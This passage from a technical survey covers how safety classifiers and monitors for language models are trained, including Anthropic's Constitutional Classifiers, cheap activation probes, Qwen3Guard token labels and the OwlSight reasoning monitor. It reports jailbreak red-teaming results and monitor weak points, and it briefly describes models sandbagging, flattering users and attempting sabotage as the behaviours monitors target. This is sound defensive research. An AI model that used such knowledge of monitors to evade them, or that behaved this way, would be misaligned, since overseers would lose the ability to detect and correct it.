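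Another control in the same experiment is called "continued rationale training", which suggests that every version started from a model already trained on traces. If so, the label-only version also benefited from traces, and the experiment compares different ways to finish training.

LR-Guard's published comparison includes label-only guards trained on two of the same datasets, though those guards differ from LR-Guard in other ways. On AEGIS2.0, a Llama-based guard scored 86.8 and LR-Guard scored 88.0. On WildGuardMix, the WildGuard model and LR-Guard both scored 88.9. LR-Guard also had annotations marking the words that made each prompt unsafe, so the 1.2-point difference on AEGIS2.0 may not come from the traces.

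The same comparison includes guards that still write out their reasoning in use. A Llama-based guard of this kind, trained on AEGIS2.0, scored 85.7 on that dataset, 1.1 points below the label-only guard. On WildGuardMix, which neither had trained on, it scored 83.4, 1.3 points above the label-only guard. A reasoning guard trained on WildGuardMix showed the same pattern, scoring 0.7 points lower than WildGuard on WildGuardMix and 1.9 points higher on AEGIS2.0. Reasoning may therefore help more under distribution shift. However, ARBITER trained on WildGuardMix did not follow the pattern, scoring within 0.1 points of WildGuard on AEGIS2.0.

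The next table collects comparisons between guards trained only on labels and guards trained with reasoning traces that do not write traces when run. F1 is on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Guard trained with traces | Its F1 | Label-only F1 | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DT-Guard, first stage, traces on every example | 82.8 | 85.6 | Nothing reported |
| DT-Guard, first stage, traces on borderline examples and half the rest | 86.0 | 85.6 | Nothing reported |
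| RealGuard, 1 billion parameters | 82.7 | 81.5 | Latent steps in use |
| RealGuard, 3 billion parameters | 84.4 | 83.0 | Latent steps in use |
| RealGuard, 8 billion parameters | 85.0 | 83.0 | Latent steps in use |
| LR-Guard, trained and tested on AEGIS2.0 | 88.0 | 86.8 | Extra tokens, extra annotations |
| LR-Guard, trained and tested on WildGuardMix | 88.9 | 88.9 | Base model, extra tokens, extra annotations |
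| Largest GuardReasoner with PSRT, compared with WildGuard | 84.4 | 83.3 | Base model, some training data, preference training, added vectors |

The label-only version of DT-Guard in the table includes intent labels, so it differs from the trace-trained version only in lacking traces. This is the cleanest comparison in the table, and it gives the least support to training on traces. RealGuard's larger gains suggest that traces may be more useful when the guard can do extra computation before its verdict. We would expect this under the format-mismatch account, since the guard can use latent steps in place of the missing trace.

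The amount of training data may matter too. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) used traces from DeepSeek-R1 to compare guards with and without reasoning, keeping the base model and training data the same. Performance rose quickly between 1,000 and 2,500 examples and levelled off after about 5,000. DT-Guard had more than 800,000 examples, and theory and experiments in other fields suggest that privileged information helps much only with far fewer. A team with a few thousand labelled messages might benefit more from traces, but it would need to train a label-only guard on the same messages to find out.

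All the scores in the table are F1 at a fixed threshold. Chegini and colleagues found that fine-tuning lowered a model's accuracy but raised its recall at 1% false positives, so the guards could rank differently at the thresholds operators use. GuardReasoner's examples could be used to test this because they have both labels and traces. A team could train one copy of a model on the labels alone and another on both, run the two copies without reasoning, and compare their recall over several seeds.

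## Human evidence: expert verdicts, reasons and disagreement

A language model that writes a reasoning trace has read the same message as the classifier it helps to train, but a human expert may know more. Compared with a crowd worker who spends a few seconds on each message, an expert has specialist knowledge, more time, tools such as a database of drug interactions, and sometimes access to secret facts.

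Most of these advantages make the label more accurate without adding information about the particular case. A toxicologist who marks a message harmful because it names a lethal dose is using a fact that holds for every message. A classifier trained on enough of her labels can learn to treat that dose as a warning sign, even if nobody states the fact. Some classified knowledge works the same way. If only government specialists know that a certain engineering question matters mainly to weapon builders, a classifier that reads the question can still learn this from their labels. But an investigator's label on the chemistry question may depend on a fact about the asker that the text does not reveal.

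### The nuclear-risk classifier

The classifier that Anthropic built with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) draws on knowledge of the general kind. NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment. They then wrote their list of risk indicators at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic, whose policy and safeguards teams turned it into a classifier.

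Anthropic generated the synthetic test prompts from examples the NNSA supplied. The agency checked the classifier's scores on these prompts, then Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the cycle.

In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful. FedScoop puts the total at more than 300, so there may have been only about 80 harmless ones. Zero false alarms in 80 prompts is consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as 3.6%. To support a claim that the rate is at most 0.1%, Anthropic would need about 3,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms. Refining a classifier between rounds of testing can also inflate its scores, unless the last round uses new prompts.

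Axios reports that Anthropic used the synthetic prompts for both training and testing, but Anthropic mentions only testing. Anthropic also does not say whether the indicators shaped the training data or are part of the instructions the classifier reads once deployed. If the deployed classifier reads them, they are not privileged information, though the classified knowledge behind them is privileged in either case.

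Anthropic deployed the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic. It caught test prompts from Anthropic staff who did not know it was running, but it also flagged harmless conversations about nuclear weapons when events in the Middle East put the subject in the news. A later step that summarises several flagged conversations together correctly identified these as discussions of current events, which Anthropic attributes to the extra context. The classifier may also have flagged them because its synthetic training prompts included too little news, which Anthropic could fix by adding such examples. Anthropic gives no error rates for real traffic.

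### Expert grades for personal advice

In a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) study, 2,302 people each talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about their health, career or relationships. AISI needed a classifier to catch harmful advice before a participant saw it. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) describe how they built it.

1. Nine advisers, including doctors, therapists and coaches, helped to write rubrics that grade advice from 0 (insignificant harm) to 4 (severe harm).
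2. GPT-4 generated questions and answers at each intended level of harm. This produced 6,707 examples.
3. Two professionals graded each example. If their grades differed by more than one point, a third professional graded it without seeing the others' scores.
4. The team ignored graders who agreed poorly with their colleagues, and removed a little over 400 examples on which the grades varied most.
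5. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, to predict the final grade.

Pareto, the company that recruited the experts, advertises a rise in accuracy from 77% to 96% in *You Can't Prompt Your Way to Safety*. Both figures appear in the institute's paper, but the 77% is the score of the same Llama model without fine-tuning, not of a model trained on crowd labels. The 19-point gain therefore includes everything the model learned from fine-tuning, such as where the graders draw the line between harmless and harmful advice, and it might have learned much of this from cheaper labels. GPT-4o scored 93% without fine-tuning, 3 points below the fine-tuned Llama model, a difference of about 13 of the 440 test examples.

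The team had asked GPT-4 for a particular level of harm in each example, so it already had a second set of labels. It could have made a better comparison by training one copy of Llama on the requested levels and another on the experts' grades, then testing both against the experts. The difference between the two results would have shown what the experts added.

The 96% also comes from an easy test, separating levels 0 and 1 from levels 3 and 4. This leaves out the middle level, which the classifier still had to handle in the study. When the model had to choose among all five levels, it was right 70% of the time.

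Removing the disputed examples made the test even easier. Luettgau and colleagues reasoned that examples human experts found hard to grade should also be hard for a language model. This is a version of the shared-difficulty assumption, and they report no test of it. Experts may disagree about an example because two schools of therapy recommend different things, but a model could easily learn which recommendation matches the rubric.

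The experts disagreed a good deal. The paper measures their agreement with Cohen's κ,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where p_o is the share of examples on which two graders agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. It was 0.35 for medical advice, 0.25 for careers, 0.23 for relationships and 0.11 for mental health. If graders used all five levels equally often, a κ of 0.11 means that they chose the same level 29% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. In its basic form, κ counts a 3 against a 4 as a complete disagreement, so the experts may have agreed much better on whether advice was harmful at all.

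During the study, the classifier checked every message from GPT-4o and had the chatbot rewrite any that it flagged. The team later reviewed the flagged messages and judged 0.09% of all messages to be potentially harmful. Without the classifier, 22 participants would have seen at least one of them. Pareto concludes that no harmful messages reached participants, but the review covered only flagged messages, so the number of harmful messages the classifier missed is unknown. No participant reported harmful or distressing content, which is some reassurance.

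Pareto also gives an example of what such grading cannot capture. "Stop taking your medication" can be good or dangerous advice, depending on the drug and the patient's history. The experts graded the same kind of text that the classifier reads, so they also had to guess if the history was missing. Their grades improve the labels but add no information from outside the deployment input.

### Training on the spread of answers

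When competent raters disagree, trainers can keep the disagreement in the training target. Suppose seven of ten raters call a message harmful. Trainers usually take the majority's answer and set the target to 1, but they could set it to 0.7 and use the same cross-entropy loss as in distillation. The table shows the loss on this message under each target.

| Classifier's probability of harm | Loss with target 1 | Loss with target 0.7 |
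|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.39 |

With a target of 1, the loss keeps falling as the classifier becomes more certain. With a target of 0.7, the loss is lowest when the classifier outputs 0.7 and more than twice as high when it is nearly certain. If a classifier currently gives the message 0.9, training on the majority label would make it more confident, while training on the spread of verdicts would make it less confident.

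Training on the ten answers as separate labels has the same effect as training on a target of 0.7, because cross-entropy is linear in the target. The method therefore needs no information beyond the labels, but it keeps the three that a majority vote discards.

DICES, a collection of chatbot conversations with safety ratings from many people, allows a test of this. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) used a version with 990 conversations, each rated by at least 58 people. The table compares a small text classifier trained on the majority's answer with the same classifier trained on the spread of answers from different numbers of raters. The KL column measures how far the classifier's probabilities are from the raters' split. The correlation measures how well the classifier's uncertainty matches the raters' disagreement.

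| Training target | KL divergence (lower is better) | Correlation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of raters | 0.323 | 0.440 |
| Spread among 3 raters | 0.082 | 0.645 |
| Spread among 10 raters | 0.065 | 0.715 |
| Spread among 20 raters | 0.061 | 0.736 |
| Spread among 58 raters | 0.054 | 0.771 |

Some of the fall in KL is expected, because training on the spread directly minimises KL on the training examples. The correlation is a more independent check, but it needs more raters, reaching only 62% of its eventual improvement with three. If 70% of all possible raters would call a message harmful, the share who do so in a sample of three has a standard error of 0.26, compared with 0.06 in a sample of 58. Kohli calls this safety experiment exploratory, and the 58-rater result comes from a single run.

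Kohli's main experiment used 3,113 pairs of sentences, each with 100 people's judgements of whether one sentence follows from the other. As a control, it also tested label smoothing, which makes every target less certain by the same amount and requires no extra raters. Label smoothing reduced the KL divergence from 0.226 to 0.175 at best, while training on the spread of people's judgements reduced it to 0.136. Only training on the spread made the classifier better at identifying which examples people dispute, raising the correlation with disagreement to 0.64. Under smoothing, the correlation stayed between 0.45 and 0.49, about the same as with majority labels.

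Accuracy was 76.9% with majority labels and 77.8% with the spread of labels, a difference that could easily be chance. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025), training on the spread gave equal or better accuracy on three datasets unrelated to safety and reduced KL divergence by 32% on average. An operator who sends uncertain cases to human reviewers could benefit from better uncertainty estimates even if the verdicts stay the same.

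### A null result on hate speech

HateXplain contains 20,148 social media posts, each labelled as hateful, offensive or normal by three annotators. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) trained the same language model on this dataset in three ways. The first version learned from each post's majority label, and the second learned from the distribution of its three labels. The third had a separate output for each of 106 annotators and averaged those outputs when it was used.

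| Training | Accuracy, undisputed posts | Accuracy, disputed posts | Confidence when wrong about hateful or offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 0.71 |
| Spread of labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 0.65 |
| One output per annotator | 82.6% | 54.5% | 0.50 |

The last column covers posts where annotators disagreed only about whether the content was hateful or offensive. Neither alternative improved accuracy on disputed posts, although both made the model less confident when it was wrong. The version with separate outputs correctly classified 24.5% of the disputed posts whose majority label was "offensive", compared with 45.4% for ordinary training.

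Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that trainers cannot fix the problem after collecting the labels, and they recommend replacing the categories with a graded scale of harm. However, their test gives other methods little room to succeed, because it scores disputed posts against the majority of three annotators. Suppose a share q of all possible annotators would call a post hateful and the rest would call it offensive. If three of them split two to one, the probability that the majority chose "hateful" is

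$$\frac{q^2(1-q)}{q^2(1-q) + q(1-q)^2} = q.$$

If q is 0.6, even a classifier that estimates q correctly and labels every such post "hateful" will match the majority on only 60% of them. An accuracy of 58% may therefore be close to the best possible, whatever the training target. A fairer test would collect many more ratings for the disputed posts and compare the classifier's probabilities with the distribution of those ratings.

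The annotators also marked the words that led to their labels. In 58% of the pairs that disagreed on these borderline posts, the two annotators' marked words overlapped by more than half. They seem to have noticed the same evidence but set different thresholds for hate, so the disagreements were probably not just carelessness.

How the trainer should handle a disagreement depends on its cause. If three of the ten raters misread the message, the target should be 1, not 0.7. If the policy is unclear, someone should rewrite it and collect new labels. The trainer should keep 0.7 only if the raters understood both the message and the policy and still disagreed. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) tries to separate these causes by modelling each rater individually. It uses another version of DICES, in which 123 people rated each of 350 exchanges and safety experts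 supplied a reference label.

Expert disagreement also doesn't measure the probability that the user means harm. Ten experts might agree that 2% of the people who send the chemistry question intend to poison someone, and still split seven to three on whether to block it.

### Marked words as supervision

The marks that HateXplain's annotators put on words are privileged information, because the deployed classifier reads posts without them. Trainers can use the marks to train the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each word contributes to the model's representation of the text.

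Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, train a model to give more weight to the marked words. Let aᵢ be the share of attention on word i, and let rᵢ be 1 if at least half of the annotators who marked words in the post chose that word, and 0 otherwise. For a post of L words, the loss is

$$\ell(\text{label}) + \alpha\,\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}(a_i - r_i)^2,$$

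with α set to 10. The second term applies only to hateful and offensive posts. This is the use of x* as something extra to predict, with the attention weights as the prediction.

The next table compares this method with ordinary training and two earlier ways of using the marks, all with the same language model, BERT. The overlap column measures how well the words with the most attention match the annotators' marks. The last three columns measure bias, each as the chance that the model scores a toxic post above a normal one, combined over several social groups.

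| Training | Accuracy | Overlap with marks | Both posts mention the group | Only the normal post mentions it | Only the toxic post mentions it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 69.0% | 0.130 | 0.762 | 0.709 | 0.757 |
| Marks guide attention, original method | 69.8% | 0.120 | 0.807 | 0.745 | 0.763 |
| Model first learns to predict hidden marks | 70.4% | 0.141 | 0.815 | 0.748 | 0.854 |
| Marks guide attention, 2025 method | 69.6% | 0.539 | 0.714 | 0.718 | 0.835 |

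Accuracy rose by 0.6 to 1.4 points. With about 2,000 test posts, each of these accuracies has a standard error of about one point, so the gains could be due to chance. Learning to predict hidden marks improved all three measures of bias. The 2025 method made the model better at recognising attacks on a group, but worse at telling hostile posts about a group from harmless ones.

The 2025 method moved attention to the marked words but hardly changed the verdicts. This is probably because the loss controls only one of BERT's 144 sets of attention weights, so the model can still reach its verdict through the others. Removing the words with the most attention lowered performance by 0.417 with the 2025 method and by 0.447 with ordinary training, which supports this explanation. The method made the highlighted words look more like a human explanation without making the model depend on them more.

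Marks might be more useful on data that differs from the training data, where they could discourage a model from relying on accidental cues such as the name of a group. The results above do not test this because the test posts come from the same collection as the training posts. Eilertsen and colleagues also tested the method in Portuguese, but they trained a separate model on Portuguese posts, so that result does not test it either. A team with expert marks could do so by training on one topic or platform and measuring recall at 1% false positives on another.

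### Scarce experts and shared mistakes

Neither of the two expert-built classifiers needed experts to label a million messages, so a shortage of experts need not rule out this approach. The AISI dataset had about 6,300 examples after filtering, and a model with 3 billion parameters did as well on it as one with 8 billion and almost as well as one with 70 billion. The NNSA supplied a list of indicators and checked the results, and Anthropic generated the prompts. DT-Guard's trainers asked experts to check only the labels that consistently conflicted with a language model's judgments. When experts delegate in this way, a non-expert or a model has to interpret their rules and may get them wrong in cases that no expert sees.

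Disagreement between experts is less of a problem if their errors are independent. Five experts who are each wrong about 20% of messages would then reach a wrong majority verdict on only 5.8%. But if they all learned the same false rule, and it gives the wrong verdict on 10% of messages, the majority will be wrong about at least those 10%, and hiring more experts with the same training will not correct those errors.

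AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda, lists biases, limited attention and moral blind spots among the sources of such systematic error. It proposes research on giving more weight to confident raters, pooling judgements, letting raters discuss a case before they rate it, and giving them more time. These are open questions, and each remedy has limits. Confidence weighting helps only if confident experts are more often right. Discussion can spread one person's mistake as well as a correct insight.

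Filtering graders by agreement, as AISI's study did, can make a shared mistake worse. The only grader who notices the mistake will disagree with everyone else, so the trainer may discard that grader's work. Before excluding anyone, the trainer could ask for written reasons on a sample of the disputed examples and have a specialist from another field read them.

### Labels that depend on hidden facts

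Expert knowledge about a particular user can also make a classifier worse. Suppose an investigator identifies ten poisoners whose messages read exactly like those of students, and the trainer labels the ten messages harmful. Many habits of spelling and phrasing have nothing to do with intent. If 500 such habits each occur in 5% of all messages, each has about a 1.2% chance of appearing in at least three of the ten. About six of the 500 will then seem at least six times as common among poisoners as among everyone else. A flexible classifier can learn these coincidences and then flag innocent people for their dialect or spelling.

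Any small training set contains such coincidences. They are more harmful here because the text contains no real sign of intent that could explain the labels instead. The coincidences would weaken with many more examples, but a team that relies on investigators is unlikely to get that many.

One remedy is to have experts label each message twice, first from the text alone and then with everything they know. If the labels match, the text was probably enough for an expert, and the trainer can use the label as usual. If they differ, the second label depends on information the classifier will not have. The trainer can instead use the text-only label or an estimate of how often messages with similar wording are harmful.

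The trainer can also test whether the classifier relies on surface cues by rewriting harmless messages in another dialect or with common spelling mistakes and checking whether the scores rise. If the missing fact matters too much for the classifier to average over its possible values, the operator has to supply it during deployment. Anthropic's summarising step does this for nuclear conversations.

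## Deployed systems and monitors: labels from the finished conversation or the outcome

A classifier that can stop an answer midway bases each score on only the prefix, the part written so far. Its training labels usually describe whole exchanges, so they contain information about text the classifier has not yet received.

Two invented training examples show the difficulty. Treat each word as one token.

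| Exchange | Answer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A | First weigh the toxin carefully | Harmful |
| B | First weigh the flour carefully | Acceptable |

The exchanges begin with the same three words, "First weigh the". If a classifier is trained to predict the final label after every word, its best score for these words is the share of training exchanges with this opening that end up harmful, here 0.5. As in distillation, the best prediction is an average, so the score is a forecast of how the exchange will end. An operator may instead want to know whether the text is already harmful, and these three words are not.

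The operator could set the threshold above 0.5. But that leaves less room between the scores for ordinary openings and those for text that has become harmful, so small scoring errors cause more false alarms.

### Written rules as the source of labels

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of Anthropic's system. The system starts from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to block and allow. For chemical weapons, for example, the constitution lists purifying restricted chemicals as harmful and explaining high-school chemistry as harmless.

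A language model without safety training writes questions for each category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Each text gets its label from the instruction that produced it. A second model removes accidental refusals, which would otherwise be harmless answers labeled "harmful". The team then rewords the examples in many ways and adds harmless material from other sources.

The classifier never receives the instruction used to generate an example, which affects training only through the label. It does receive a general description of its task, so the policy as a whole is not entirely privileged. When the policy changes, the team can edit the rules and generate new examples. The method depends on the generating model following its instructions. If the model is instructed to write a harmless question but writes a dangerous one, the question is mislabeled as harmless.

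One of the system's classifiers scores the chatbot's answers as they appear. Write p_t for its probability of harm after t tokens, with y again 1 for harmful and 0 for acceptable. For an exchange of T tokens, training minimises

$$\lambda\,\ell_{\text{next}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(y,\,p_t),$$

where ℓ_next is the usual loss for predicting the next token and stops the model from drifting too far from ordinary language. Every prefix gets the final label, as in the example.

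During training, the team gradually replaces p_t with the highest score so far. This matches how the classifier works when deployed, because once it has stopped an answer, a low score on later text cannot restart it. The change also lowers the scores of harmless openings. In the example, a high score on the first three words now adds to the loss on all five words of exchange B, while exchange A can still reach a high score at "toxin". The best score for the shared opening falls from 0.5 to 3/8. If both answers continued for another 98 words, it would fall to 3/106, or about 0.03. But only the highest-scoring token affects the weights, which can make training unstable, so the team phases the change in.

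Anthropic tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to try to extract answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 actively participated. Sharma and colleagues report more than 3,000 hours of effort, based on an estimate from usage logs of 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. However, the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which is too high for practical use.

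An improved system, with a smaller underlying model and rules about chemical weapons only, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7%. In automated tests, the chatbot blocked more than 95% of jailbreaks with classifiers and 14% without them. The 3,000 hours of human testing were done on different classifiers, so these results do not show that one system combined the robustness found in that testing with such small increases in refusals and computation.

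### Cheaper monitors

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tried to reduce the computation safety classifiers need by reusing the chatbot's own activations. They trained monitors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which were requests for information about biological weapons. The monitors classified only users' prompts. Their score combined recall at false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, giving more weight to the lower rates.

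The comparison was with separate classifiers of several sizes. True costs are confidential, so those marked with an asterisk are illustrative.

| Monitor | Cost, as a share of the chatbot's computation | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's last layer, retrained | 4.25%* | Slightly above a separate classifier costing 25% |
| Probe with a moving average | 0.1%* | Between classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
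| Probe after an added question about harm | 3% | Between classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe on the average of the whole prompt | 0.1%* | Below a classifier costing 0.6% |

The two probes that need the least compute are trained the same way. Both learn from the average of the activations over the complete prompt, so each label always describes exactly the text the probe is trained on. They differ only in use. One again averages over the whole prompt, while the other scores each token and outputs the highest value reached by a moving average of those scores.

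Suppose a probe gives the five words of exchange A the raw scores −3, −3, −3, 3 and 3, which correspond to probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95. The average raw score is −0.6, or a probability of 0.35, so the probe misses exchange A even though it detected the toxin. A moving average of the probabilities that gives half its weight to the newest word reaches 0.72. In a long prompt with one dangerous sentence, the overall average would obscure the danger even more.

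Monitors made by retraining only a model's last layer had a higher loss on held-out synthetic data than monitors made by training a whole model, even when their test performance was the same. A team that chose its monitor by that loss could therefore have rejected one that generalises well. The test prompts included attacks that people had devised against other classifiers, but nobody had attacked these monitors directly. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that the monitors might do worse against an adversary who did.

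### A loss that concentrates on the harmful part

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, from January 2026, builds on this work with a probe that scores answers as well as prompts. The probe computes a raw score at every token and averages it over the last 16, so that one odd token cannot stop an answer. Call the averaged score z_t. Cunningham and colleagues then minimise a weighted loss,

$$\sum_t w_t\,\ell\big(y,\,\sigma(z_t)\big), \qquad w_t=\frac{e^{z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{z_s/\tau}}.$$

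The weights add up to 1, and tokens with high scores get most of the weight. The temperature τ, which the team set to 1, controls how strongly the weight is concentrated on those tokens. With a very high temperature, all tokens would count equally, and every prefix would again get the final label.

We can compare the two losses on the five-word example by leaving out the averaging and using two possible probes. Both give 0.95 to the last two words of exchange A and 0.05 to the last two words of exchange B. One gives the shared opening 0.5 and the other 0.05. The table shows each loss, with the unweighted one averaged over the five words.

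| Loss | Opening scored 0.5 | Opening scored 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Final label on every prefix, exchange A | 0.44 | 1.85 |
| Final label on every prefix, exchange B | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| **Total** | **0.87** | **1.90** |
| Weighted loss, exchange A | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Weighted loss, exchange B | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| **Total** | **0.77** | **0.11** |

The unweighted loss is lower for the probe that scores the harmless opening 0.5, while the weighted loss is lower for the one that scores it 0.05. In exchange A, the low-scoring opening gets only 0.4% of the weight, because e⁻³ is about 0.05 and e³ is about 20, so disagreeing with the final label there adds almost nothing to the probe's loss. In exchange B, an opening scored 0.5 gets 97% of the weight, so nearly all of the probe's error there counts towards its loss.

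A probe cannot get a low loss by scoring everything as harmless, because at least part of every harmful exchange has to receive a high score. If all five words of exchange A received a score of 0.05, for example, the weights would be equal and the loss would be 3.05.

The weighted loss gives up some early warning. Suppose nine out of ten exchanges with a certain opening end up harmful. A classifier trained with the final label on every prefix would score the opening 0.9, and the operator could stop the answer at once. The weighted loss penalizes a low score on the opening only slightly as long as the later text scores highly, but it heavily penalizes a high score in the one harmless exchange. The alarm will therefore tend to come later. That is acceptable if the opening is harmless in itself, but not if the first sentence already reveals what the user wanted.

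Cunningham and colleagues tested the loss on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, at their usual refusal rate of 0.1%. Attackers succeeded most often against the probe with neither weighting nor averaging over tokens. Adding either one lowered the success rate, and using both lowered it most, to about 1.4%. The combination also beat the highest-score-so-far method from 2025. This is useful evidence because only the use of the labels changed, not the training examples.

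The team replaced the synthetic labels with probabilities from a large classifier that had read the whole exchange, and the probe performed about as well as before. The probe also stopped improving after about a quarter of the available data. A linear probe with that many examples gains little from the less noisy targets that a teacher model can provide.

### Two stages and their results on real traffic

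In the final system, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 classifies the exchanges that the probe flags. The final raw score for those exchanges is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Many false alarms from the probe are acceptable because each one only sends the exchange to the classifier.

An earlier two-stage version used a small language model instead of the probe. That model used about 77% of the total compute and passed about 10% of traffic to the second stage. The probe uses almost no compute, which removes nearly all of that 77%, and it passes on only 5.5% of traffic, which roughly halves the rest. The newer version therefore needs about an eighth of the compute, which matches the saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

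The next table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
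| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, both language models | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, probe first | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is large and clear. The gain in robustness is less certain, because testers found only one vulnerability in the last system in 198,000 attempts. If its vulnerability rate were the same as that of the two-stage system before it, they would expect to find 1.7, and would find one or none about half the time. At the oldest system's rate, they would still find one or none about 12% of the time. The bounties, questions and guarded models also changed between tests.

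Most of the apparent drop in refusal rate that Anthropic reports, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%, came before the probe was added. Anthropic's rebuilt version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

A refusal rate on real traffic combines false alarms with correctly blocked requests, and it leaves out harmful exchanges that nobody flagged. It also cannot show what the richer labels contributed, because no two rows of the table differ only in their labels. From one system to the next, Anthropic changed the underlying models, the text each classifier reads, the number of stages and parts of the training process.

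Researchers could isolate the effect of the labels by training two copies of one probe on the same exchanges, one with labels from the finished exchange and the other with labels from a judge who had read only the prefix. They would then compare the two copies' recall at the same false positive rate and how much harmful text each let through before stopping an answer.

### Labels for individual tokens

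The Qwen team at Alibaba built prefix labels of this second kind. Its *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard model that scores each token of an answer, and a method for finding the token at which an answer becomes harmful. For each answer with the label "unsafe" or "controversial", the method checks every prefix in two ways:

1. Several language models each continue the answer from that point, and a guard model judges the completed answers. The prefix passes if at least 85% of them are unsafe or controversial.
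2. A large language model judges the prefix alone, with instructions not to guess what comes next.

The boundary is the first token at which both checks agree. That token and all later ones get the answer's original label, and the earlier ones count as safe. In exchange A, the boundary would probably fall at "toxin".

The first check bases its forecast on many possible endings, not just the one that happened. The second tests whether the text is already harmful. Both are necessary because, when a user has asked how to poison someone, most continuations of the single word "First" may be harmful even though the word itself is not.

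Apart from the original label, neither check depends on how the answer actually ended. With enough computing power, a classifier could in principle reach the same result from the prefix, just as it could write its own reasoning trace. This makes the labels easier to learn than labels that depend on unseen text, but producing them takes a lot of computation. At a hypothetical 20 continuations per token, a 500-token answer requires 10,000 continuations.

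Random variation can also move the boundary. Suppose that, for each of ten consecutive prefixes, 70% of possible continuations are harmful. With 20 sampled continuations, each prefix has an 11% chance of reaching the 85% threshold by luck. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one of the ten reaches it is about two in three. Since the method takes the first prefix that passes, such errors tend to place the boundary too early, unless the second check catches them.

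The Qwen team found that the 85% threshold agreed well with human annotations, and reports only a modest loss of performance compared with a guard that reads complete answers. That comparison does not show whether token labels are better than a weighted loss on final labels, which need no continuations.

Token labels can take less work to produce. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) used simple rules to label the tokens in 29,000 pairs of prompts and answers. After reading an average of 18% of the tokens, its monitor performed nearly as well as detectors that read complete answers. This result depends on the data as well as the labels, because a monitor can stop early only if harmful answers show signs of harm early.

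Accuracy per token can make a monitor look much better than it is, because rare errors accumulate over a long answer. *NExT-Guard* (2026), which proposes a streaming monitor that needs no token-level labels, counts an answer as flagged if a monitor triggers at any token. Under this rule, a monitor with a 0.01% chance of a false alarm at each token would flag 4.9% of harmless 500-token answers if its errors were independent. The true figure would be lower because the scores of neighbouring tokens are usually correlated.

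The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* also measures the effect of correcting labels. The team split its training data in two, trained a larger model on each half and used it to correct the other half's labels. This raised the average F1 of a 4-billion-parameter guard that reads whole messages by 0.5 to 1.1 points on prompts and 0.5 to 0.8 points on answers. The larger model had no information beyond the text, so the gain came from better labels alone.

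### When an outcome may serve as a label

A model finishes an answer within seconds, but the consequences of an AI agent's actions may take much longer to appear and may be ambiguous. *OwlSight* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets out a rule for when such an outcome can be used as a training label.

OwlSight is a 4-billion-parameter monitor that reads another model's reasoning trace. Unlike the guard models that were trained on traces but had to work without them, OwlSight receives the trace when deployed. The operator describes a behaviour in words, such as leaking a particular password, and OwlSight estimates whether that behaviour shapes the reasoning. It does not receive the final answer, tool results or the consequences of any action, although some of its training labels come from them.

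Under the rule, an outcome may serve as a label only if it settles the question without anyone reading the reasoning. It does not qualify if it could have several causes. A wrong answer that agrees with the user, for instance, may come from a wish to please or from ignorance. Three of the eleven behaviours in the training data have labels based on outcomes:

- Following instructions. A program checks whether the final answer meets every requirement.
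- Sycophancy, or giving in to the user's opinion. The experimenters compare the model's answers with and without a cue from the user.
- Sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. They compare its performance with and without pressure to underperform.

For most of the other behaviours, a language model or a human reviewer reads the trace and judges whether it meets the description, because labels based on the outcome can miss failed attempts. In OwlSight's training set, for example, the attempt failed in 500 of the 1,000 positive examples of sabotage. Labelling by whether damage occurred would have marked those 500 as harmless and trained the monitor to ignore failed sabotage.

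The same applies to a classifier of agents' commands. A log that records the loss of a customer's files is a sound label for "this command deletes files" but a poor one for "this agent is working against its user". The user may have asked for the deletion, and a hostile command that another safeguard blocked does no damage.

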